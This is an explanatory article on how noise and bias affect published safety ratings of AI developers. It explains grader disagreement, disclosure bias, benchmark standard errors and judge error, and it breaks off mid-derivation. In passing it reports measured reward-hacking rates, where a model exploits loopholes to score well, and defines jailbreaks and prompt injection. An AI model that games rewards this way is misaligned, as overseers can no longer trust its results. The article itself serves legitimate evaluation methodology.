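# Comparing AI developers' safety performance when safety scores are estimated with noise

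## What safety ratings of AI developers measure

A safety rating of AI developers is a published assessment of how well the companies that build advanced AI systems manage the dangers of those systems. An organisation collects evidence about each company, marks it against a list of criteria and combines the marks into a number or letter grade. The grades form a league table. Each grade is an estimate, because a different panel of graders or set of test questions would have produced a somewhat different result. Some differences between companies are small enough for this variation to affect the comparison.

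One of the broadest ratings is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Scores follow the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table's last column gives the scores from the previous edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

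| Developer | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Score, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not in that edition |

(OpenAI's letter is a C in FLI's table and a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is probably right. In every other row the letter is the highest grade whose value the score reaches, and a C+ starts at 2.3.)

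### How the FLI index arrives at a score

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compile the evidence into grading sheets for each domain. Most of the evidence is public and comes from company policies, research papers, benchmark results, press reports, and the technical documents that developers release with their models. The rest comes from a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers read the sheets for domains in their own field and give each company a letter grade in each domain. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, so a reviewer who cares most about whistleblower protection can base the governance grade mainly on that. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

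If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score, after both averages, rises by a seventh of a sixth of a point, or 0.024. That is more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, which is 0.01. The effect is larger when fewer reviewers grade the domain.

The six domains also measure different kinds of things. The safety frameworks domain grades companies' written policies for identifying and containing catastrophic risks. Current harms covers both models' results on safety benchmarks and the company's conduct, including its incident record and military work. Information sharing mostly measures disclosure, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own survey. A score of 2.66 combines all of these measures. FLI concedes that companies control what they reveal, which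 makes it hard to distinguish a developer with poor practices from one that simply doesn't disclose its practices.

### What the other ratings score

SaferAI, a research non-profit, assesses only one kind of document, the company's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They weighted the criteria by their own view of importance, and the four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process) each count for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and a second scored the fourth, then two more checked every score for consistency. Anthropic came first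 with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. G42 came third with 24%, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

Scores depend a good deal on wording, so a company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". They do not measure whether a company keeps its promises. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally appear. The criteria also do not test whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything.

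*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including how likely the company is to comply and whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk to an acceptable level. It acknowledged that many of these criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders might score them inconsistently. SaferAI's checklist is less ambitious, but outsiders can check more of it because SaferAI prints the quotation and reasoning behind each mark.

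Stanford's transparency index measures only disclosure. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies out of 100, with one point for each of 100 indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. A company earns the points for water consumption and risk thresholds by publishing them, even if its consumption is high or its thresholds are lax. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was 40.69. Anthropic, which ranks first in both FLI's and SaferAI's tables, is in a middle group that averages 36.

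The transparency scores also depend on who compiles the information. The Stanford team asks companies to report on their own practices, but it had to compile the information itself for six of the thirteen companies. Only 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page.

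Another rating measures whether companies kept their word. Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangers before release and guarding them against theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about three quarters of the results, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83.3%, and Apple scored 13.3%. The rating measures conduct as the companies themselves describe it, because the team used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024. A zero on an indicator means that the team found no adequate public evidence, though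 the company may have met the indicator without disclosing it.

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives companies percentage scores for what they do to avert catastrophic risks. It covers much more than safety frameworks, but it was last updated in September 2025.

Unlike ratings based on documents, a tracker by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures only what models do. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a second-hand account of reporting by TechCrunch. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. However, a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions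 in material the model reads. A company's measured safety therefore depends on the model and the hazard tested.

Because the ratings measure different things, they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI put Meta (21%) a point above Google DeepMind (20%). They say this is because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that leaves the company discretion. AI Lab Watch, by contrast, had Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, and FLI also places Google DeepMind well ahead.

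Agreement between two ratings is weaker confirmation if they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) bases its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers do the grading. It also takes part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI's researchers missed a passage in a company's framework, FLI's reviewers might well miss it too.

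### Level, bias, noise and gap

A little notation keeps these matters apart. For developer $i$ in any one rating, write

$$s_i = \theta_i + b_i + e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the published score. The true level, $\theta_i$, is the score that an error-free measurement of the same thing would give. Bias, $b_i$, is the error that would stay the same if the measurement were repeated. Noise, $e_i$, is the error that would change with different graders, test items or test runs. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of $e_i$ over repetitions, which describes the typical size of the noise.

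Whether a safety score is biased depends on what the reader takes it to measure. Meta, for example, has one true level for the commitments in its framework and another for its transparency, and measuring them more carefully would not make them equal. If a developer has excellent internal safeguards but publishes nothing, a low transparency score is accurate. As a measure of the developer's safety, the same score is biased downward, and adding a hundred graders would not remove that bias.

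Bias can also raise scores. Wang and colleagues gave companies that make no audio or image models the points for watermarking audio and images, because the commitment did not apply to them. This rule is defensible if the score is meant to measure broken promises, but it overstates those companies' effort, and a second team that followed the same rule would overstate it too.

Subtracting one developer's score from another's removes only the bias that the two scores share. Bias from undisclosed information stays in the difference because some companies publish far more than others.

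The frontier, $F$, is the best safety practice taken as the reference point. It can be the best practice observed among developers, or a standard set from outside. A developer's gap is then the frontier minus its level:

$$g_i = F - \theta_i$$

Noise alone can put two developers in the wrong order. Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have true levels of 2.0 and 1.8 on FLI's scale. The rating is unbiased, and each score has a standard error of 0.3 (chosen for illustration, not estimated from any real index). One year the panel scores Alder 0.15 too low and Birch 0.2 too high, so the published scores are 2.00 for Birch and 1.85 for Alder. Neither error is unusual, since both are smaller than the standard error.

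How often would this happen? Assume that the two errors are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. The variances then add, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$$

Birch comes out ahead whenever noise shifts the difference by more than 0.2 (0.47 standard errors) in its favour, which happens about 32% of the time. The wrong company would lead in 49% of editions if the true difference were 0.01, and in about 1% if it were a full point. These figures assume that the errors in the two scores are independent, which is a simplification because the same reviewers often mark both companies. A reviewer who is harsh with everyone lowers both scores, so that part of the noise cancels.

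### Four questions for a league table

People use safety ratings to judge which developer is ahead, how far each one is from best practice, which have improved, and what to reward. The same scores can be useful for one of these judgments and almost useless for another.

Which developer is ahead depends only on the order of their true safety levels. Anthropic and Mistral are 2.33 points apart in FLI's table, so only very large errors could have reversed their order. The scores give no real basis for ranking Z.ai against Alibaba Cloud. To judge pairs with gaps between these extremes, a reader needs the standard errors, but FLI keeps confidential the individual grades that could be used to estimate them.

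A company's distance from best practice depends on the frontier it is measured against. Anthropic's measured gap is zero and Mistral's is 2.33 if the frontier is the best-scoring company, but the gaps are 1.34 and 3.67 if it is a plain A (4.0). A bias shared by all the scores doesn't affect comparisons between companies, but it does affect gaps from an outside standard such as an A. A panel that marks every company half a point too low adds half a point to each of those gaps.

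Measuring improvement requires comparing scores from two editions of an index, and both scores contain noise. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses arrows to mark changes in letter grade, so OpenAI has a downward arrow for a fall of 0.03, while Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud have none for falls of 0.07 and 0.11. Larger changes, such as Meta's gain of 0.22 and xAI's loss of 0.52, seem more likely to be real. But FLI added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey. Part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than worse practice.

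What to reward depends partly on the purpose of the reward. A prize for the highest score would go to Anthropic, and a prize for improvement would go to Meta, whose score is half of Anthropic's. A scheme based on rank would treat Z.ai as unchanged because it came fifth in both editions, even though its score fell by 0.24. Any such scheme also gives developers a reason to work on the score itself. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and concluded that a company's effort in the exercise considerably influences its result.

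## Errors in scores given by expert graders

Most safety ratings depend on graders who read evidence about a company and decide its mark. A mark can be wrong because the grader is strict with everyone or thinks unusually well or badly of one company, because the criteria suit some companies better than others, or because evidence is missing. A statistical method called generalizability theory separates these errors. Researchers in educational testing use it for exams in which several examiners mark several tasks, which is much like a panel grading AI developers.

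Generalizability theory treats each potential source of error, such as the examiners or the questions, as a separate "facet" and estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, contrast this with the older practice of putting all the noise into a single error term. An exam board can use the separate estimates to decide whether to hire more examiners or set more questions.

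### The noise in an average grade

Let $x_{ijk}$ be the mark that grader $j$ gives developer $i$ on criterion $k$. It breaks down into

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + d_i + g_j + c_k + (dg)_{ij} + (dc)_{ik} + (gc)_{jk} + r_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all marks, $d_i$ is how far the developer's true level is above or below that average, $g_j$ is the grader's general leniency and $c_k$ is how easy the criterion is. The terms in brackets are effects specific to a particular pair. The term $(dg)_{ij}$ is grader $j$'s extra leniency towards developer $i$, $(dc)_{ik}$ is how much criterion $k$ suits that developer, and $(gc)_{jk}$ is the grader's extra leniency on that criterion. The remainder is $r_{ijk}$.

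Write $\sigma^2$ with the matching subscript for the variance of each term, $n_g$ for the number of graders and $n_c$ for the number of criteria. If every grader marks every developer on every criterion, and the score is the plain average, the noise that matters for comparing developers has variance

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{dg}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{dc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_g n_c}$$

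Tavakol and Brennan call this the relative error variance and recommend it when the interest is in rank order. A reader who wants to know a developer's actual level, for example whether it deserves a B, needs the absolute error variance, which adds the general effects of graders and criteria:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{g}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{c}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{gc}}{n_g n_c}$$

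The square root of either error variance is a standard error. Doubling the number of graders halves the first term of the relative error variance but does not change the second, which falls only if the rating uses more criteria.

The terms can differ greatly in size. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018), three untrained raters judged how creatively 80 people answered prompts such as thinking of uses for a brick. The raters' general strictness accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings on these prompts (57% on a second type of prompt), while their disagreement about particular people accounted for only 1% (2.5% on the second type). Another 20% came from people doing better on one prompt than on another. With three raters and two prompts, the second term of the relative error variance is about 26 times the first,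 so a third prompt would have improved the comparison far more than a fourth rater. Graders of AI companies may well disagree more about particular companies, since they already have opinions about them.

Whether the choice of criteria counts as noise depends on what the reader wants the score to represent. If the 100 indicators in Stanford's transparency index are a sample of the questions that someone could reasonably have asked, $\sigma^2_{dc}$ is error, but if they define transparency, it isn't, because a different list would measure something else. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that holding the essay tasks fixed makes agreement between raters look high, because the variation due to the choice of task, which is typically large, is then counted as true differences instead of error.

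The transparency index gives some idea of how much the choice of indicators can affect scores. In the 2023 scores from Stanford CRFM, Hugging Face earned 86% of the points on data labour and none on risks, while OpenAI earned 14% and 57%. More questions about risks and fewer about labour would have favoured OpenAI. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, and 55 of the 100 were completely new.

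### When a strict grader matters

Alder and Birch, the hypothetical companies from earlier, have true levels of 2.0 and 1.8. Suppose one grader marks every company half a point too low and another marks every company half a point too high. If both grade both companies, Alder gets 1.5 and 2.5 and Birch gets 1.3 and 2.3. The averages are 2.0 and 1.8, so Alder keeps its lead of 0.2. The graders' leniency cancels when one average is subtracted from the other because the same $g_j$ terms appear in both. But if only the strict grader marks Alder and only the lenient one marks Birch, Birch scores higher, 2.3 to 1.5.

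If each company has separate graders, differences in the graders' strictness become part of the relative error, whose first term grows to $(\sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{dg})/n_g$. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* describes the same problem for schools, where two schools rated by their own teachers can get different scores because the teachers see things differently. If graders varied in strictness as much as the raters of brick uses did, using separate graders would make the graders' contribution to the noise about 24 times as large.

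The panel for the AI Safety Index falls between these two designs, since FLI's reviewers graded only the domains in their own field. If everyone assigned to a domain graded all nine companies in it, as FLI's description suggests, reviewers' strictness still cancels in comparisons between companies, but not in comparisons between domains. FLI calls existential safety the weakest domain across the industry, and the best grade for that domain is a D+. Companies may be worst at it, but its reviewers may also have been stricter, and a reader cannot separate the two explanations using the published scores. If a reviewer skipped a company, strictness would also affect comparisons between companies, because the absence of a strict or lenient reviewer would raise or lower that company's score.

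A reviewer's strictness also doesn't cancel out when one of the companies being compared is already at the bottom of the scale. A reviewer who is a full letter stricter than the rest lowers a C to a D but can't lower an F. Strict reviewers therefore narrow the measured gap between the leaders and companies such as Mistral, which has an F in five of the six domains.

SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because one researcher gave the initial scores for governance and another gave those for the other three dimensions. Stelling and colleagues report that a company matching the highest score any company received on each criterion would get 75% for governance and at most 54% for any other dimension. They suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, which is plausible, but a more lenient governance scorer would produce the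 same pattern. The two colleagues who reviewed the scores checked for consistency between companies, not between dimensions.

### How often graders agree

The direct way to measure grader noise is to have two people score the same thing independently. Two researchers on the Stanford CRFM team did this for 1,000 combinations of company and indicator in the first transparency index, in 2023, then discussed their disagreements. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeated the procedure, as did the 2025 edition and the study of companies' commitments to the White House.

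| Rating | Marks given twice | Disagreements | Agreement | Implied standard error, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 1.9 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 1.9 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 1.6 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 4.5 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the others. If two graders differ on a share $q$ of yes-or-no marks, the noise variance of a single mark is $q/2$, and the average of two marks has half of that. For a percentage score built from $m$ indicators, the standard error is then

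$$100\sqrt{\frac{q}{4m}}$$

This assumes that graders who disagree on one indicator are no more likely to disagree on the next. The White House study comes out worse partly because its graders disagreed more and partly because it averages their disagreements over only 30 indicators. The discussions afterwards probably removed some of the noise, but nobody has measured how much, because that would require a second team to repeat the whole process.

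Raw agreement is also too generous a measure, since two graders who guessed would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Stanford CRFM gives a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, so the graders achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. For the White House study, kappa would be about 0.5 if each grader awarded points at roughly the final average rate of 53%. Wang and colleagues describe their agreement as substantial, a word that the usual scale for kappa reserves for values above 0.6. They blame the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments and on how much the detail in companies' documents varied. It is hard to fault the graders for this. One indicator asks whether a company takes steps to "advance privacy", and two careful people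 could easily answer that differently.

Most disagreements between researchers scoring the 2023 transparency index arose because one had overlooked relevant information or because the two interpreted an indicator differently. Errors from overlooked information vary between researchers, as noise does, but they nearly always lower the score. Wan and colleagues incidentally got a measure of this problem when they ran an AI agent alongside their own search for the six companies that did not submit a report in 2025. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the team found information that the agent had missed on an average of 8. Extra information doesn't always change a score, and people still had to remove irrelevant material that the agent found. Even so, two graders working from the team's evidence alone could have agreed on a zero because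 neither had the right document.

Companies' appeals reveal some of these errors. In 2023, all ten companies replied to their draft scores, and eight contested an average of 8.75 marks each. Their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points, so roughly one challenge in seven succeeded. The 2024 team replaced this two-week process with several weeks of emails and video meetings, in which companies also disclosed new information. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, including a 19-point gain for AI21 Labs.

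A rise of nearly ten points is about six times the standard error implied by the graders' disagreements. Some of the rise is real change, because a company that publishes something new during the appeal has become more transparent. The rest is error not reflected in the agreement rate. Appeals are also lopsided, because a company has good reason to contest a point that graders wrongly withheld but no reason to report one they wrongly gave.

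SaferAI's procedure produces no agreement rate. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and say they revised their scores "until disagreements were minimal". This may well have improved the scores, but it leaves one settled score per criterion and no independent repeat scores from which to estimate the noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) analyses the equivalent problem for a single AI model that grades other models' answers. With only one judge, no statistic can separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers and criteria.

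A reader can still work out how much disagreement would matter. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving a company from 25% to 50% on one of them would change its total by 0.38 points. Five such changes in the same direction would add up to nearly two points, about the gap between Google DeepMind (20%) and Microsoft (18%). SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so others can regrade them. If an independent team regraded even a random hundred, it would supply the missing estimate of how much graders disagree.

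### An assumed standard error for the FLI index

The reviewers for the AI Safety Index grade separately, but FLI keeps their individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so outsiders cannot compute a standard error. FLI could publish the spread of grades in each domain while still protecting its reviewers' confidentiality.

Later examples therefore use an assumed standard error of 0.20 FLI points. This is an illustration, not an estimate. It is the value that would result if each of the seven reviewers gave a company an overall score and those scores had a standard deviation of 0.53, about half a letter grade:

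$$\frac{0.53}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.20$$

The standard error of 0.20 for one company's score would fall to 0.11 if the standard deviation were 0.3, and rise to 0.38 if it were a full letter grade. It would also be higher with fewer reviewers per domain (0.27 with four), and lower if reviewers who were generous to a company in one domain tended to be harsh on it in another. It reflects only disagreement about particular companies, not shared strictness or the choice of indicators. If the errors for two companies are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.20 \approx 0.28$.

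On this assumption, the reliability of the index would be about 0.94. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences, or $\sigma^2_d/(\sigma^2_d + \sigma^2_{\text{rel}})$ in the notation above. The nine scores for summer 2026 have a variance of 0.72, of which noise would account for 0.04. Reliability would be this high mainly because the index includes companies with scores as far apart as Anthropic's and Mistral's, and it does not make the ranking of companies with nearly equal scores any more certain.

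The standard error would also leave out error caused by mistakes in the evidence. All the reviewers of a domain read the same grading sheet, so if FLI's staff overlooked a policy, every reviewer who relied on the sheet would miss it too. In generalizability theory, the compilation of evidence is a facet with a single condition, so adding reviewers doesn't reduce the error it contributes, and comparing their grades wouldn't reveal it.

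### Errors that a larger panel would leave in place

Adding reviewers doesn't reduce bias. Suppose a company scores 0.3 points too low because it hasn't disclosed some of its practices. Expanding the panel from seven reviewers to 28 would halve the standard error from 0.20 to 0.10, but the typical total error, $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard error}^2}$, would fall only from 0.36 to 0.32.

Low disclosure is probably the largest source of bias when people read these scores as measures of safety. The five companies that answered FLI's 2026 survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. This is probably partly because companies lose marks for not answering, and partly because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. Answering does not guarantee a good grade, even in governance, where three of the four indicators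 concern whistleblowing, the subject of 16 of the 35 survey questions. Z.ai answered and has an F in that domain, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and has a D-.

FLI acknowledges the problem and says it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the standards of countries where firms are expected to publish their own policies. Wang and colleagues argue that rating companies on public evidence is fairer, because each company decides what to publish and so controls its own score. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria cover things that companies ought to document publicly anyway. These are good reasons to rate disclosure, but a low disclosure score still isn't evidence of poor practice.

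Treating commitments as conduct usually biases scores in the other direction. A company can promise more than it does, and Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage promises made mainly for reputation. FLI can't verify companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful. In the White House study, Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that they credited constructive steps even when the company also acted against those steps, so that they could apply one consistent baseline. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it will overstate the conduct of any company that does both.

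Graders' own positions and ties may also affect their scores. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, to write its framework, and gave G42 the second-highest score for governance (38%). Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and anyone can check their reasoning for favouritism. But G42 could have had an advantage even if the scoring was fair, because a company that drafts its framework with help from the people who write the criteria is likely to include what the criteria cover.

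The objection to FLI is ideological rather than financial. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several prominent researchers and advocates on its panel share that concern, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger. FLI replies in its report that it picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

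General pessimism among the reviewers would lower every company's score and so have little effect on comparisons between companies. Disapproval of particular companies could distort those comparisons. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company that opposes such a ban on principle loses credit. Close agreement among the reviewers would not show that the scores are right, since people with similar convictions can make the same mistakes.

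Mistral, which came last, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Customers can download and modify Mistral's open-weight models, and the company argues that this lets businesses build in the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit in the current harms domain, where one indicator is whether a developer prevents further training from disabling a model's safeguards. A company can hardly guarantee this if anyone can download its models. A low mark is accurate if people remove the safeguards and cause harm, but if customers mostly add their own controls, the index doesn't include them.

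Mistral's release of model weights doesn't explain its other grades as easily. A company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among the companies that had promised one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and had not delivered it. FLI recommends that Mistral publish a framework and governance structure, engage with existential safety and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Ratings also differ in how they treat openness. Stanford's transparency index awards a point for releasing a model's weights, a decision that may lower a developer's grade from FLI.

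## Errors in scores from tests of models

Some of the evidence in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) current harms domain comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that testers send to a model before scoring its answers. Two of these benchmarks, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, come from Stanford. HELM Safety averages scores from five tests, covering topics such as social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). AIR-Bench, built from government regulations and company policies (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, *AIR-BENCH 2024*, 2024), measures how often a model refuses risky requests. The best possible score is 1. FLI retrieved the scores on 31 May 2026.

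| Developer | Model tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6-max-preview | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | Deepseek-v4-pro | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | Mistral-large-2512 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
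| Meta | Muse Spark | not available | not available |

Google's row can't be right. Its five HELM Safety results average 0.70, which would put it seventh of eight. The printed average of 0.87 is correct only if a score of 0.00 on BBQ, the test of social bias, is left out. That zero may itself be an error, because HELM marks BBQ by exact match and a model that answers in an unexpected format may score zero. On AIR-Bench, Google's four domain scores run from 0.81 to 0.85, so their average can't be 0.77, however they are weighted. Mistakes like these can be larger than any of the sampling noise described below, and standard errors don't include them.

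### The noise in a failure rate

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts and gets 20 unsafe answers, an observed failure rate $\hat p$ of 2%. If the prompts are independent draws from a much larger pool of possible prompts, the rate has a binomial standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

or 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving its width would take four times as many prompts.

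Now suppose a second model gives 30 unsafe answers. If each model had its own sample of prompts, the difference of one point would have a standard error of 0.70 points, and chance could easily explain it. But benchmarks normally give every model the same prompts, and a hard prompt is hard for both. Say that 15 prompts defeated both models, 5 defeated only the first and 15 defeated only the second. Only the 20 prompts on which the models differ affect the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is

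$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(5+15) - \frac{(15-5)^2}{n}} \approx 0.0045$$

The second model's failure rate is now 2.2 standard errors higher, which would usually count as evidence of a real difference. Readers need the results for each prompt to do this calculation. Zeng and colleagues publish theirs, including the models' answers and the reasons for each mark.

### Related prompts and repeated runs

The binomial formula understates the noise when prompts resemble one another. Zeng and colleagues wrote 5 to 10 base prompts for each of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, then reworded each prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with a claim of expert authority. The benchmark's 5,694 prompts are therefore 1,898 requests in three versions. A model that helps with one version will often help with the other two, so the three answers contain less information than answers to three unrelated prompts.

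In the example of 20 failures in 1,000, imagine that the prompts are 200 requests in five wordings each, and that the failures are four requests on which the model failed in every wording. The tester has really seen 4 failures in 200. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(x_i - \hat p)\Big)^2}$$

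Here $x_i$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $c$ indexes the clusters. The result is 0.0099, more than twice the binomial figure.

When only summary scores are available, a reader can approximate the effect of clustering. If clusters have equal size $m$ and answers in the same cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, clustering multiplies the variance of a score by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per category, so the factor would be 4.4 if $\rho$ were 0.2 (an assumption, since $\rho$ can't be estimated from FLI's table). Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over OpenAI would then fall from 2.2 standard errors to 1.0. Both figures ignore the precision gained by using the same prompts for both models.

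A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Let $p_i$ be the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt $i$. If a tester runs each of $n$ unrelated prompts $K$ times, the variance of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nK}$$

Running a test more times reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from randomness in the model's responses. On a test of 1,000 prompts, if every prompt has a 2% chance of failure, ten runs cut the standard error from 0.44 percentage points to 0.14. If 20 of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, the standard error stays at 0.44 points after ten runs.

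These two models would also pose different dangers, though both have a failure rate of 2%. Someone who tries a prompt ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer from the model that fails at random. Repeating a prompt doesn't help with the other model, so the person would have to find one of the 20 prompts it fails on.

### When a test finds no failures

Three of the eight models score 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five tests in HELM Safety. The binomial formula gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

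$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ independent prompts in a test, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at about $3/n$. The limit is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. A model with a 0.3% failure rate would give about 3,000 unsafe answers to a million such requests. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure. The limit is higher when prompts are related. If 1,000 prompts are 200 requests, each worded five ways, and the five wordings always succeed or fail together, $n$ is 200 and the limit is 1.5%.

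### Errors by an automated judge

People rarely read all the answers. HELM Safety uses two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, to judge answers in four of its five tests. Such a judge makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some safe answers as unsafe, and it misses some unsafe ones. Let $t$ be its true-positive rate, the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that it flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge will report on average

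$$q = tp + f(1-p)$$

When failures are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than real failures. A judge that catches 98% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would give a measured failure rate of 1.5% for a model whose true rate is 0.5%.

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

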